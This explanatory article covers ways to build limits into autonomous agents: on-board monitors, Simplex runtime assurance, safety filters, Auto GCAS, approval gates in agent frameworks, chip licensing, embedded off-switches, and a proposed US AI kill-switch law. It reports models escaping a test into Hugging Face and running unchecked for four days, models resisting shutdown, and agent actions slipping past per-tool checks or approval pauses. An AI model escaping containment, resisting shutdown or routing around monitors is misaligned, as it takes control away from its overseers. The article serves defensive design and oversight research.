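# Can behavioural limits be built into the hardware that autonomous agents carry?

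## What does it mean for an agent to carry its own limits, and why would anyone want that?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Delivery robots, military drones and coding assistants that run commands on a programmer's computer are examples, as would be the self-copying space probes that some writers imagine. Because nobody approves each action, the people who build and own such agents usually want some limit on what the agents can do. They can put that limit in a control room or in the agent itself. A limit inside the agent may be a separate component that monitors the rest and intervenes, or a property of the hardware, such as a motor too weak to go fast. Engineers built both kinds of limit into machines long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence.

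The best-known definitions of autonomy in AI research describe a system that acts on its surroundings "in pursuit of its own agenda", or one that is independent of a human operator. Hooker and Kim (2019) collect these definitions in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* and object that they leave out reasons. Following Kant, they argue that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions of coherence. On their view, a truly autonomous machine would therefore carry its ethics as an internal constraint on its own reasoning. A speed limit built into a robot is internal in a much weaker sense, because it travels with the robot but is no more part of its reasoning than a fence would be. This separation appeals to safety engineers because the limit holds even when the robot's reasoning is bad.

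### One robot, three arrangements

Suppose a wheeled delivery robot carries groceries along the pavement. Software called the planner picks its route and speed. The owner wants the robot never to exceed walking speed, about 5 km/h, and has three ways to achieve this.

The owner can hire an operator who watches the robot's cameras from an office and sends a stop command when it goes too fast. This is central supervision, in which a person or system elsewhere oversees the agent over a communication link. Or the owner can fit a small on-board checker between the planner and the wheels to read every motor command and replace "8 km/h" with "5 km/h". This is an embedded monitor, a component that the agent carries, that is separate from its decision-making, and that can block or replace its actions. The remaining option is to buy a motor and gears that cannot turn the wheels faster than walking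 speed. This is a substrate-level constraint, a limit that is a property of the hardware itself. Nothing has to detect the forbidden action, because the robot cannot perform it.

The line between the last two can be hard to draw. Many motor controllers store their top speed as a number in a settings file. Such a cap belongs with the monitors, even though it seems like part of the hardware, because it lasts only until someone rewrites the number.

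### Anderson's three conditions

Checking mechanisms are usually judged by three conditions from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write his own programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

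Anderson included the size condition because people have grounds for saying that a mechanism works only if they can examine all of it. The Air Force already employed "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems, and they had always succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

He applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. A register in its hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to do anything useful, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a mode that suspended the register's check, so the machine did not always invoke the check. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and test teams had already broken into it more than once. A designer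 of robots or AI chips can make the same mistake by leaving a route around a hardware limit.

The delivery robot's operator sits in another building, where the planner cannot alter her. But she depends on the robot's own cameras and reports, so a faulty robot can give her false information. The larger problem is that the robot moves whether or not she is looking. If it waited for her approval before each movement, she would satisfy the "always invoked" condition, but the robot would no longer be autonomous. It is also impossible to test a person completely, or a large AI model doing her job.

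A carefully designed on-board checker can meet all three conditions. Every command has to pass through it, so the planner must have no other connection to the motor. A checker that the planner can bypass does not qualify, and neither does one that only reads the log afterwards. The checker also needs memory that the planner cannot write to. The size condition limits which rules it can enforce. Comparing a commanded speed with a fixed number takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can test exhaustively. Deciding whether the shape ahead is a child requires a camera and a trained neural network, and nobody knows how to test such a network completely.

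The slow motor is not strictly a reference monitor, because it checks nothing, but it does well by the same standards. No command can bypass it, and an engineer can measure its top speed on a test bench in an afternoon. Software cannot change its gears, though someone with tools and a spare motor can. The limit also covers only the motor, so a loaded robot may roll down a steep ramp faster than its motor could drive it.

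Software agents raise the same questions. Many people's first idea for limiting them is to write the rule into the prompt, the text of instructions that a language model receives before it starts work. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges such rules by Anderson's conditions and finds that they meet none. The model that the rule should restrain also reads and applies it. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. They found 11 intact and 65 missing altogether, and most of the missing ones were protections. In their experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, access checks sat in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so an action that one tool refused could still go ahead by another path. This is the same as the Honeywell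 problem of fifty years earlier. They conclude that the monitor has to sit outside the model.

### Five tools from computer security

Anderson assumed that the system knows who its users are, that guards protect the building, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. Those were fair assumptions for a locked computer room, but any passer-by can reach a robot on a pavement. Engineers have since developed tools that provide part of what he assumed, and five of them matter for limits that an agent carries.

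A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The robot's maker keeps one secret and publishes the other. The maker uses the secret key and a file, such as a new speed rule, to compute a string of digits that nobody without the secret key could produce. Anyone with the public key can check that string against the file, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. The robot can therefore accept rules from its maker and refuse those from anyone else.

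A signature doesn't guarantee that a message is recent, so a genuine "all clear" from last year still passes the check today. To prevent this, whoever asks the question sends along a nonce, a random number used only once. The signed answer must include that nonce, so an old answer won't work.

Secure boot checks the signatures on a device's software when the device starts. A short program stored permanently in the chip checks the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on until the whole system is running. If a check fails, start-up stops. Secure boot controls only what the device loads, so it does not catch mistakes in properly signed software.

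Attestation lets someone at a distance find out what software the device loaded. As it starts, the device computes a fingerprint of each piece of software. Suppose a city inspector then sends it a nonce, a number used only once. The chip signs the fingerprints and the nonce together, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the inspector compares the signed fingerprints with those of the approved speed checker. She learns which hardware and software the robot is running. Attestation doesn't show whether that software is any good, so somebody must have established that beforehand.

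A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. An embedded monitor can run there, on the same chip as the planner it restrains. All five tools work well against hostile software, but they are much less certain to work against a person who has physical access to the device and plenty of time.

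### Why put the limit on board, and why not

The oldest argument for on-board limits is delay. An operator has to notice a problem, decide what to do, and send a command that takes time to arrive, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. A checker next to the motor acts before the wheels turn. Connections also fail in tunnels and lifts, and sometimes because somebody has jammed them. A robot limited only by radio commands then has no limit, unless its designer has also built in a rule to stop when the signal is lost, which is itself an on-board limit.

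Human supervision is also hard to scale. An operator who watches twenty robots can give each of them three minutes of attention an hour, and a company with ten thousand robots would need five hundred such operators on every shift. With on-board checkers, each new robot brings its own. They are also better for privacy. Supervising the delivery robot centrally means streaming video of pavements and front doors to an office, where someone may store it. The on-board checker needs only the speed of the wheels and can delete it a moment later.

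The centre is also a valuable target. Anderson warned that a malicious user who controls one node of a computer network may compromise the whole network. An office that can command every robot in a city is such a node, because an intruder there could control the robots without touching any of them.

One argument for central oversight is that some problems can be detected only with reports from the whole fleet. One robot stopping outside a fire station is unremarkable, but forty stopping there at once would block the fire engines. Each robot's on-board checker would still pass every command, because no robot would have broken its speed limit.

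A person at the centre can also allow for circumstances that the rule's author did not foresee. A robot halfway across a road with a lorry approaching ought to exceed walking speed for two seconds, but the slow motor or a simple checker would prevent it. Rules also contain mistakes. An office can correct a bad instruction the same afternoon, while correcting a bad gear ratio in ten thousand robots requires a recall. Anderson held that security is unlikely to work unless designers include it from the start, so anyone who wants a carried limit also has to know what it should be before the machine leaves the factory.

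These arguments mostly concern different tasks, so real designs tend to combine onboard limits with remote control. A sensible delivery robot would have a low-powered motor, a checker that keeps it slow near people, and an operator who handles unusual cases and sends signed corrections to the checker's rules. But if the operator can change the rules remotely, whoever controls the operator's signing keys controls the limit. Some proposals combine the two more closely, for example with a chip that stops working unless it holds a recent signed permission, or licence, from an authority elsewhere. Other agents, such as space probes, are too far away for any central authority to reach in time. For these, the research group Forethought has imagined a "nightwatchman", a monitoring AI aboard every probe.

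AI agents that run in data centres are normally supervised centrally today. AI models monitor them, flag suspicious behaviour and alert staff who can pause it, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026.

### A switch in the hardware or a switch in the law

In *Agents, Architecture, and Alignment*, a September 2025 keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued that this is not enough. Most safety work, he said, is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure, that it will do the right thing and that somebody can pull the plug. "It has to be built into the hardware," he said, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. He thinks the models are devious and wanted to make sure that people can pull the plug, though he did not claim that they had lost that ability.

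TechRadar lists a mixture of measures. Real-time kill switches in AI clusters, the large groups of linked computers on which models run, would strengthen central supervision by letting supervisors intervene through the hardware. Telemetry, a constant stream of readings from the machines, would give them data to monitor. Secure execution paths in the processors come nearest to a substrate-level constraint. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* summed up the talk's message as the need for computing on a far larger scale, so safety was not the main subject. Still, Ho leads OpenAI's hardware programme and is in a position to act on the argument. The company has since announced its own chip, Jalapeño, for running trained models.

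In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would instead require developers to keep a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The capability would not have to be in the hardware, so a command from the company's own control room would be enough.

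The government would step in after an incident. A developer would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. Reportable incidents include unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order the developer to take measures up to a full shutdown. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

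The sponsors see the gap as a legal one. No law requires developers to keep a working off switch, and the Commerce Department recently had to stretch an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, as Lieu's office explained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would close that gap but do less about Ho's worry, since it makes the developer responsible for a switch that he is not sure will always work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also noted that models can resist being switched off and that some have already tried. The bill does count interference with a shutdown as an incident, but the remedy is another order to the same company, which may have only the same switch.

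A switch also helps only if somebody knows to press it. Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

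The bill might not have covered the episode that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which an agent loose on the internet has left. It is harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model, since the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others.

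In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he would do that as a member of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

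## How does a monitor carried on board work?

The simplest embedded monitors, like the delivery robot's speed checker, compare one number with another. But walking speed is safe on an empty pavement and dangerous one step from a wall, so a more useful monitor has to predict the result of a command. Engineers call this kind of checking runtime assurance because it happens while the machine runs, not only before it leaves the factory.

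### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, Simplex, puts two controllers in one machine. The primary controller carries out the task, and it can be a neural network, a person or a program too complicated to verify. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking. A monitor selects which of the two commands the motors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted the design, by then about twenty years old, to machines with many separate controllers.

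*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks each command from the primary controller before it reaches the motors. The monitor takes the machine's current position and speed, and uses a model of the machine to predict the state the command would put it in a moment later. If that state lies in the "safe set", the monitor passes the command through unchanged. If not, it sends the backup controller's command to the motors instead. In the paper's simulations, this check runs ten times a second.

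The safe set contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the machine out of trouble indefinitely. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes can save. The definition gives a short proof that the design works. The machine starts in the safe set, and every command that the monitor passes leads to another state in the set. When the monitor rejects a command, the machine is still in the set, and the backup controller can keep it there.

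This proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so the owner can replace that controller with a newer neural network without redoing the proof. This is why the design still attracts people who work with AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as its foundation for safety during operation because nobody can yet completely verify realistic systems with learned components.

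For a complicated machine, working out the whole safe set in advance may be impossible. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the state the command is predicted to lead to, and pass the command only if the simulated machine ends up somewhere known to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller doesn't need to be verified. The backup controller proposes an escape path, and the monitor checks it. If a new path fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

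The monitor and the switch must still be correct. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that they form a trusted base only if the designer isolates them properly and the check is enough to ensure safety. *S3A* (2012) isolates its decision module and safety controller by putting them on a different chip from the main controller, as a defence against malware in the main controller.

### How reaction time limits speed

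Suppose that the delivery robot's backup controller is its brake, and that an obstacle stands d metres ahead. The robot travels at speed v. A time t passes before the brakes act, and they then slow the robot at a rate a. It covers a distance v·t before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while braking, so the monitor should let it move only if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Suppose a robot has 1 m in which to stop and brakes at 2 m/s². An on-board monitor with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds can permit a speed of about 1.81 m/s. The robot would roll 0.18 m before braking and 0.82 m while braking. A remote supervisor with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds can permit only about 1.24 m/s, because the robot would cover 0.62 m before the brakes acted.

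The robot's top speed is 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s, so it could approach the obstacle at full speed with the on-board monitor but would have to slow down with the remote supervisor. A half-second delay is also optimistic for a human operator on a mobile connection. A two-second delay would lower the limit to 0.47 m/s.

The rule can fail if the numbers in it are wrong. On wet leaves the brakes might slow the robot at 1 m/s² instead of 2. A robot that the monitor had allowed to travel at 1.81 m/s would then need 1.82 m to stop and would hit the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee fails when the real machine differs too much from the model. The usual remedy is to assume bad conditions all the time. Setting a = 1 m/s² in the formula lowers the on-board limit to 1.32 m/s, which slows the robot on dry days too.

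### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch can let a robot drive at full speed until the last moment and then make it brake as hard as it can. Near the boundary, the robot may also flip back and forth between the two controllers. This wears out motors and annoys passengers. A safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Xu and colleagues developed with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

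The engineer starts with a function h(x) that gives every state x of the machine a number. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the command, f(x) is the change that would happen without any command, and g(x) is the effect of the command on each part of the state. The filter accepts a command only if

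∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each part of the state, so the whole first term is the rate at which h rises or falls. The engineer also chooses α, an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, α(h(x)) is large and h may fall quickly, but on the boundary α(h(x)) is zero, so h may not fall and the machine cannot cross. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command.

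For the delivery robot, the state is the pair (d, v) and the command u is its acceleration. Ignoring the reaction time, a suitable function is h = 2ad − v², which is positive as long as the robot can still stop. With α(h) = k·h, where k is a positive constant, the condition becomes

u ≤ −a + k·h/(2v)

At 1 m/s, one metre from the obstacle and with a = 2 m/s², h is 3. If k is 1 per second, the robot must already brake at 0.5 m/s². If k is 2, it may still accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 2 m/s and the same distance, h is zero and the robot must brake fully whatever k is. The constant k therefore determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial machines in which a single parameter sets this timing.

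Full braking always satisfies the robot's condition, so the filter can always find an acceptable command. With several rules and a weak motor, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that detect such conflicts in advance for one mathematically simple class of machines. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no acceptable command.

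Somebody also has to decide which rule matters most. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft system that handles the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, the system may break the airspace rule to avoid the ground.

### Auto GCAS

The main field evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots. Flying into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the US Air Force article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force began fitting F-16s with Auto GCAS in September 2014, and the F-35 has had it since 2019.

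Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. On the F-16, the aircraft always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS takes control only when the predicted path no longer clears the terrain by a set margin, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is going to miss the ground.

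In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times over the radio. As he made the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was in effect a remote supervisor who saw the problem early and had a working radio, but only the unconscious pilot could have carried out his commands.

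Two undated web pages give different totals for the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two organisations developed the system together, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. Still, the May 2016 video leaves little doubt about the save it shows. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two more saves within four months of the first installations. In the last two months of 2014, two F-16 pilots died in the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent.

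The pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery, start one or turn the system off. For low flying, the pilot can choose a mode with smaller margins and less protection. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow to pull up safely. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

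Auto GCAS had to avoid nuisance activations, in which it takes the controls from a pilot who doesn't need help. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could wait, a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report this design standard rather than a count of nuisance activations in service, so the evidence on them is weaker than the evidence on saves.

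Auto GCAS fails Anderson's test for a reference monitor because the pilot it supervises can switch it off. The Air Force can accept this because a conscious pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. The designer of a monitor for an AI agent cannot assume that the agent wants what the monitor is meant to ensure, so someone other than the agent must control the override.

### Sensors and a safe place to stop

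A monitor gets all its information about the world from its sensors and data. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The map doesn't show other aircraft, so the laboratory and its partners built a second system to prevent mid-air collisions, which selects from nine manoeuvres.

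A monitor that acts on bad data can cause an accident. If the navigation unit failed and gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not intervene if a part it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection. A delivery robot's monitor should instead intervene when the distance sensor fails, by stopping the robot.

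Backup sensing is harder to verify than backup braking, because the designer has to know that the second system won't make the same mistake as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, with a safety component that cooperates with the machine-learning component. The paper notes that two copies of the same software tend to share the same faults, so it favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

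The robot can stop on sensor failure because a robot at rest stays at rest, so its designer only has to show that it can brake in time. Even for a robot, though, stopping is not always safe, for instance on a level crossing. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller can fly it in a circle at a safe height, and that a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, while a suitable orbit needs no thrust. Auto GCAS has no lasting fallback. It hands control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground, so somebody still has to fly it.

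### Agents driven by language models

When a language model plans a robot's actions, many sensible rules concern the order of events, such as "keep the oven door shut until the oven is off". Temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "until", can state such rules exactly. A program can then track what has happened and block any action that would break a rule. In 2023 researchers at Brown University proposed software of this kind, called a "safety chip", for robots that take their plans from language models. It translated rules from English into temporal logic and removed unsafe actions from the model's options. The check is exact, but the translation can be wrong, and the robot still needs a sensor to tell whether the oven is off.

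*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. A gate holds each change until it passes a set procedure. The gate enforces the procedure strictly, but the judgement about whether the change makes sense is still probabilistic.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, combine several limits in one system for robots. The language model cannot command the motors directly. It writes a "session", a file that describes the task, the robot and the conditions for success, and separate software carries it out. There are five layers of protection:

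- A check before the start rejects the session if the robot, its sensors and the control software do not fit together, or if the session asks for an operation that it has no permission to use.
- Converters translate the planned actions into the robot's own units and coordinates, and reject malformed commands.
- A component called SafetyGuard compares each command with limits on position, speed and acceleration. It can reject the command, halt the robot or, where the rules allow, reduce the command to a permitted value.
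- A watchdog ends the session if any component stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal.
- The robot's own joint limits, collision detection and emergency stop remain active even if all the software above them fails.

The system learns from its failures between sessions, but it cannot change these limits.

The design is sensible, but the evidence for its safety is thin. Liu and colleagues describe three tests on real robots, in which they feed the system incompatible configurations, send it commands that break the limits, and time the emergency stop. They do not report a rejection rate or a stopping time. They list 19 robot platforms and mark six as tested. Most of their numbers concern task success, such as a rise of 7 to 9 percentage points on a simulated household benchmark when the system checks failed attempts and tries again. They also acknowledge that the watchdog is delayed because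 it finds new work by reading a file at intervals, while a real robot needs a response to safety violations within milliseconds. The stopping-distance formula gives how much slower a robot must move to allow for such a delay.

Software agents have no moving parts to stop, so their limits usually take the form of approval requests, cancel buttons and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls stop work in progress in six widely used software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework. Five of them can pause and ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause, so a payment could go through before the person clicked "reject".

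Some actions still run while an approval request is pending because an agent often starts several actions at once, and the request pauses only its own branch. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to see when this happens. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did.

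He then put four language models in control, using three tasks that tend to produce parallel actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the system was supposedly waiting for a person. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. These are older models now, but the fault is in the frameworks, which carried out the dangerous combination whenever a model proposed it.

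Khan chose the tasks to provoke the problem, so the 18 percent rate does not describe ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that he did not design, the models mostly made their changes one at a time, but GPT-4o still combined two or more consequential changes in 9 of the 52 batches that would have needed approval. An operator who relies on the pause is therefore relying partly on the model's tendency to make changes one at a time.

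Cancelling was unreliable too. All five Python frameworks could report that a run was cancelled and still let an action finish if it was running in a separate thread. Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks reported a timeout, but the action still took effect afterwards. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action had finished. OpenAI's kit refused to set a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, which avoids a misleading report.

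Li and colleagues concluded that the monitor must sit outside the model, and Khan's results suggest that it should also sit outside the framework. His remedy, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must release each action before it takes effect. It holds actions that need approval, refuses rejected ones and blocks any that arrive late from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the check added about a millisecond to each change.

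If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool can bypass it, so Khan also had the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error instead of acting without permission. But the gate does not undo half-finished work. If an agent has deleted the old copy of a file and the operator rejects the step that would save the new one, the agent stops and the file is lost.

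## How can a limit be built into the hardware itself?

Physical limits such as the delivery robot's slow gears are old and cheap, but they apply to everyone at all times. If an authority wants to be able to stop a machine later, or only for some owners, the hardware must require permission to work. Such designs are much newer, and their inventors mostly had data-centre chips in mind.

### Gears, radios and read-only memory

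Using a weak motor is an unreliable way to keep a delivery robot at walking speed if the robot also has to climb ramps. A loaded robot weighing 40 kg, with rolling resistance equal to 2 percent of its weight, needs about 11 watts to hold 5 km/h on level ground and about 65 watts to climb a one-in-ten ramp at the same speed. A motor powerful enough for the ramp could therefore drive the robot at nearly 30 km/h on level ground, ignoring air resistance.

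The gears limit speed better. An electric motor on a fixed voltage has a top speed, and the gear ratio converts it into a top speed for the wheels. But gears that halve the speed also double the force, so a slower robot can push harder against someone it has pinned to a wall. A robot that is both slow and gentle needs slow gears and a weak motor, and it may then be unable to climb the ramp.

Leaving out a radio is a stricter limit than switching one off, because software can switch a radio back on. A device without a radio cannot send its camera pictures wirelessly, whatever program it runs, though someone can still plug in a cable. The owner also can't supervise the device remotely or correct its rules quickly.

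Read-only memory can permanently store information such as a speed limit or a regulator's public key, but another circuit has to read that information and act on it. In the strictest form, mask ROM, the manufacturer builds the data into the pattern of the circuit, so no later command can change it and any mistake lasts as long as the chip. Another kind uses tiny fuses that a chip can set once and never reset, which makes it suitable for counters that must only go up.

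Such a circuit may be an interlock, which lets a machine act only while certain conditions hold. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens. Engineers have traditionally kept interlocks separate from the electronics that monitor a machine, which makes faults harder to diagnose afterwards. *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) describes a design that combines the two on a low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange by loading a new configuration. The interlock therefore lasts only as long as unauthorised people cannot load a different configuration.

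### Offline licensing

Leaving out a radio restricts the owner as much as a thief. Offline licensing treats them differently by making a chip stop working unless it holds a recent signed permission. Groups led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp proposed this for AI chips, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a detailed version. Petrie wanted to support American export controls. A smuggled chip is hard to trace under those controls, but with licensing it would soon stop working.

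The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has already used. The chip then records the serial number so that the licence cannot be reused, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter, which counts down while the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

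Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use up in about six and a half days. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they correspond closely to time in use, but a cycle count doesn't show what the chip is computing.

The appeal of this version was that it could be introduced quickly. Petrie put the check in the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions, so an update could add it to chips already sold. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100, then a leading AI chip, appeared to have the necessary security features. The documentation did not include the amount of protected memory free for recording used licences, which Petrie thought might be only tens or hundreds of bits.

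Saved-up licences are a weak point, because an owner who has them can keep running the chip after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

Firmware licensing is more like a speed cap in a settings file than like slow gears, because the check is a program. Secure boot protects the check from being replaced, but the main processor would work without the check.

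### The embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into the circuits that do the chip's ordinary work. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit throughout the chip, and each performs some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. A block does its job only while it has permission, which it gets and uses up as follows:

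1. The block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits. The chip sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM. If the signature is good, the block increases its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
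4. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block performs.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops. Without its share of the work, the chip's overall computation goes wrong.

A simple "stop" command would be easier to build, but the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore regard an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops if new licences stop arriving for any reason, so a broken connection has the same effect as a refusal to renew. To address this, they propose making licences last for days and, in an emergency, carrying nonces and licences by satellite or on a physical storage device.

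The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The chip would have so many blocks so that disabling one would achieve little. However, they may complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a chip even when its owner has permission.

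The scheme fails if a block ever repeats a nonce, because an old licence would then work again. Petrie estimates the risk by counting all the licences that might exist after five years, with 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², which is about what the ten thousand blocks per chip in its cost estimate would produce. The difference hardly matters, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the smaller count and 1 in 10²⁵ with the larger.

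That estimate assumes the random number generator is good, which is hard to prove. Petrie proposes that some blocks instead use a counter recorded in one-way fuses. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuses.

### The guarantee processor

An off-switch controls only whether a chip is allowed to run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to enforce rules about the work the chip does. The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, came up with the original concept. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned three reports on flexHEGs from a group that included Petrie and Aarne.

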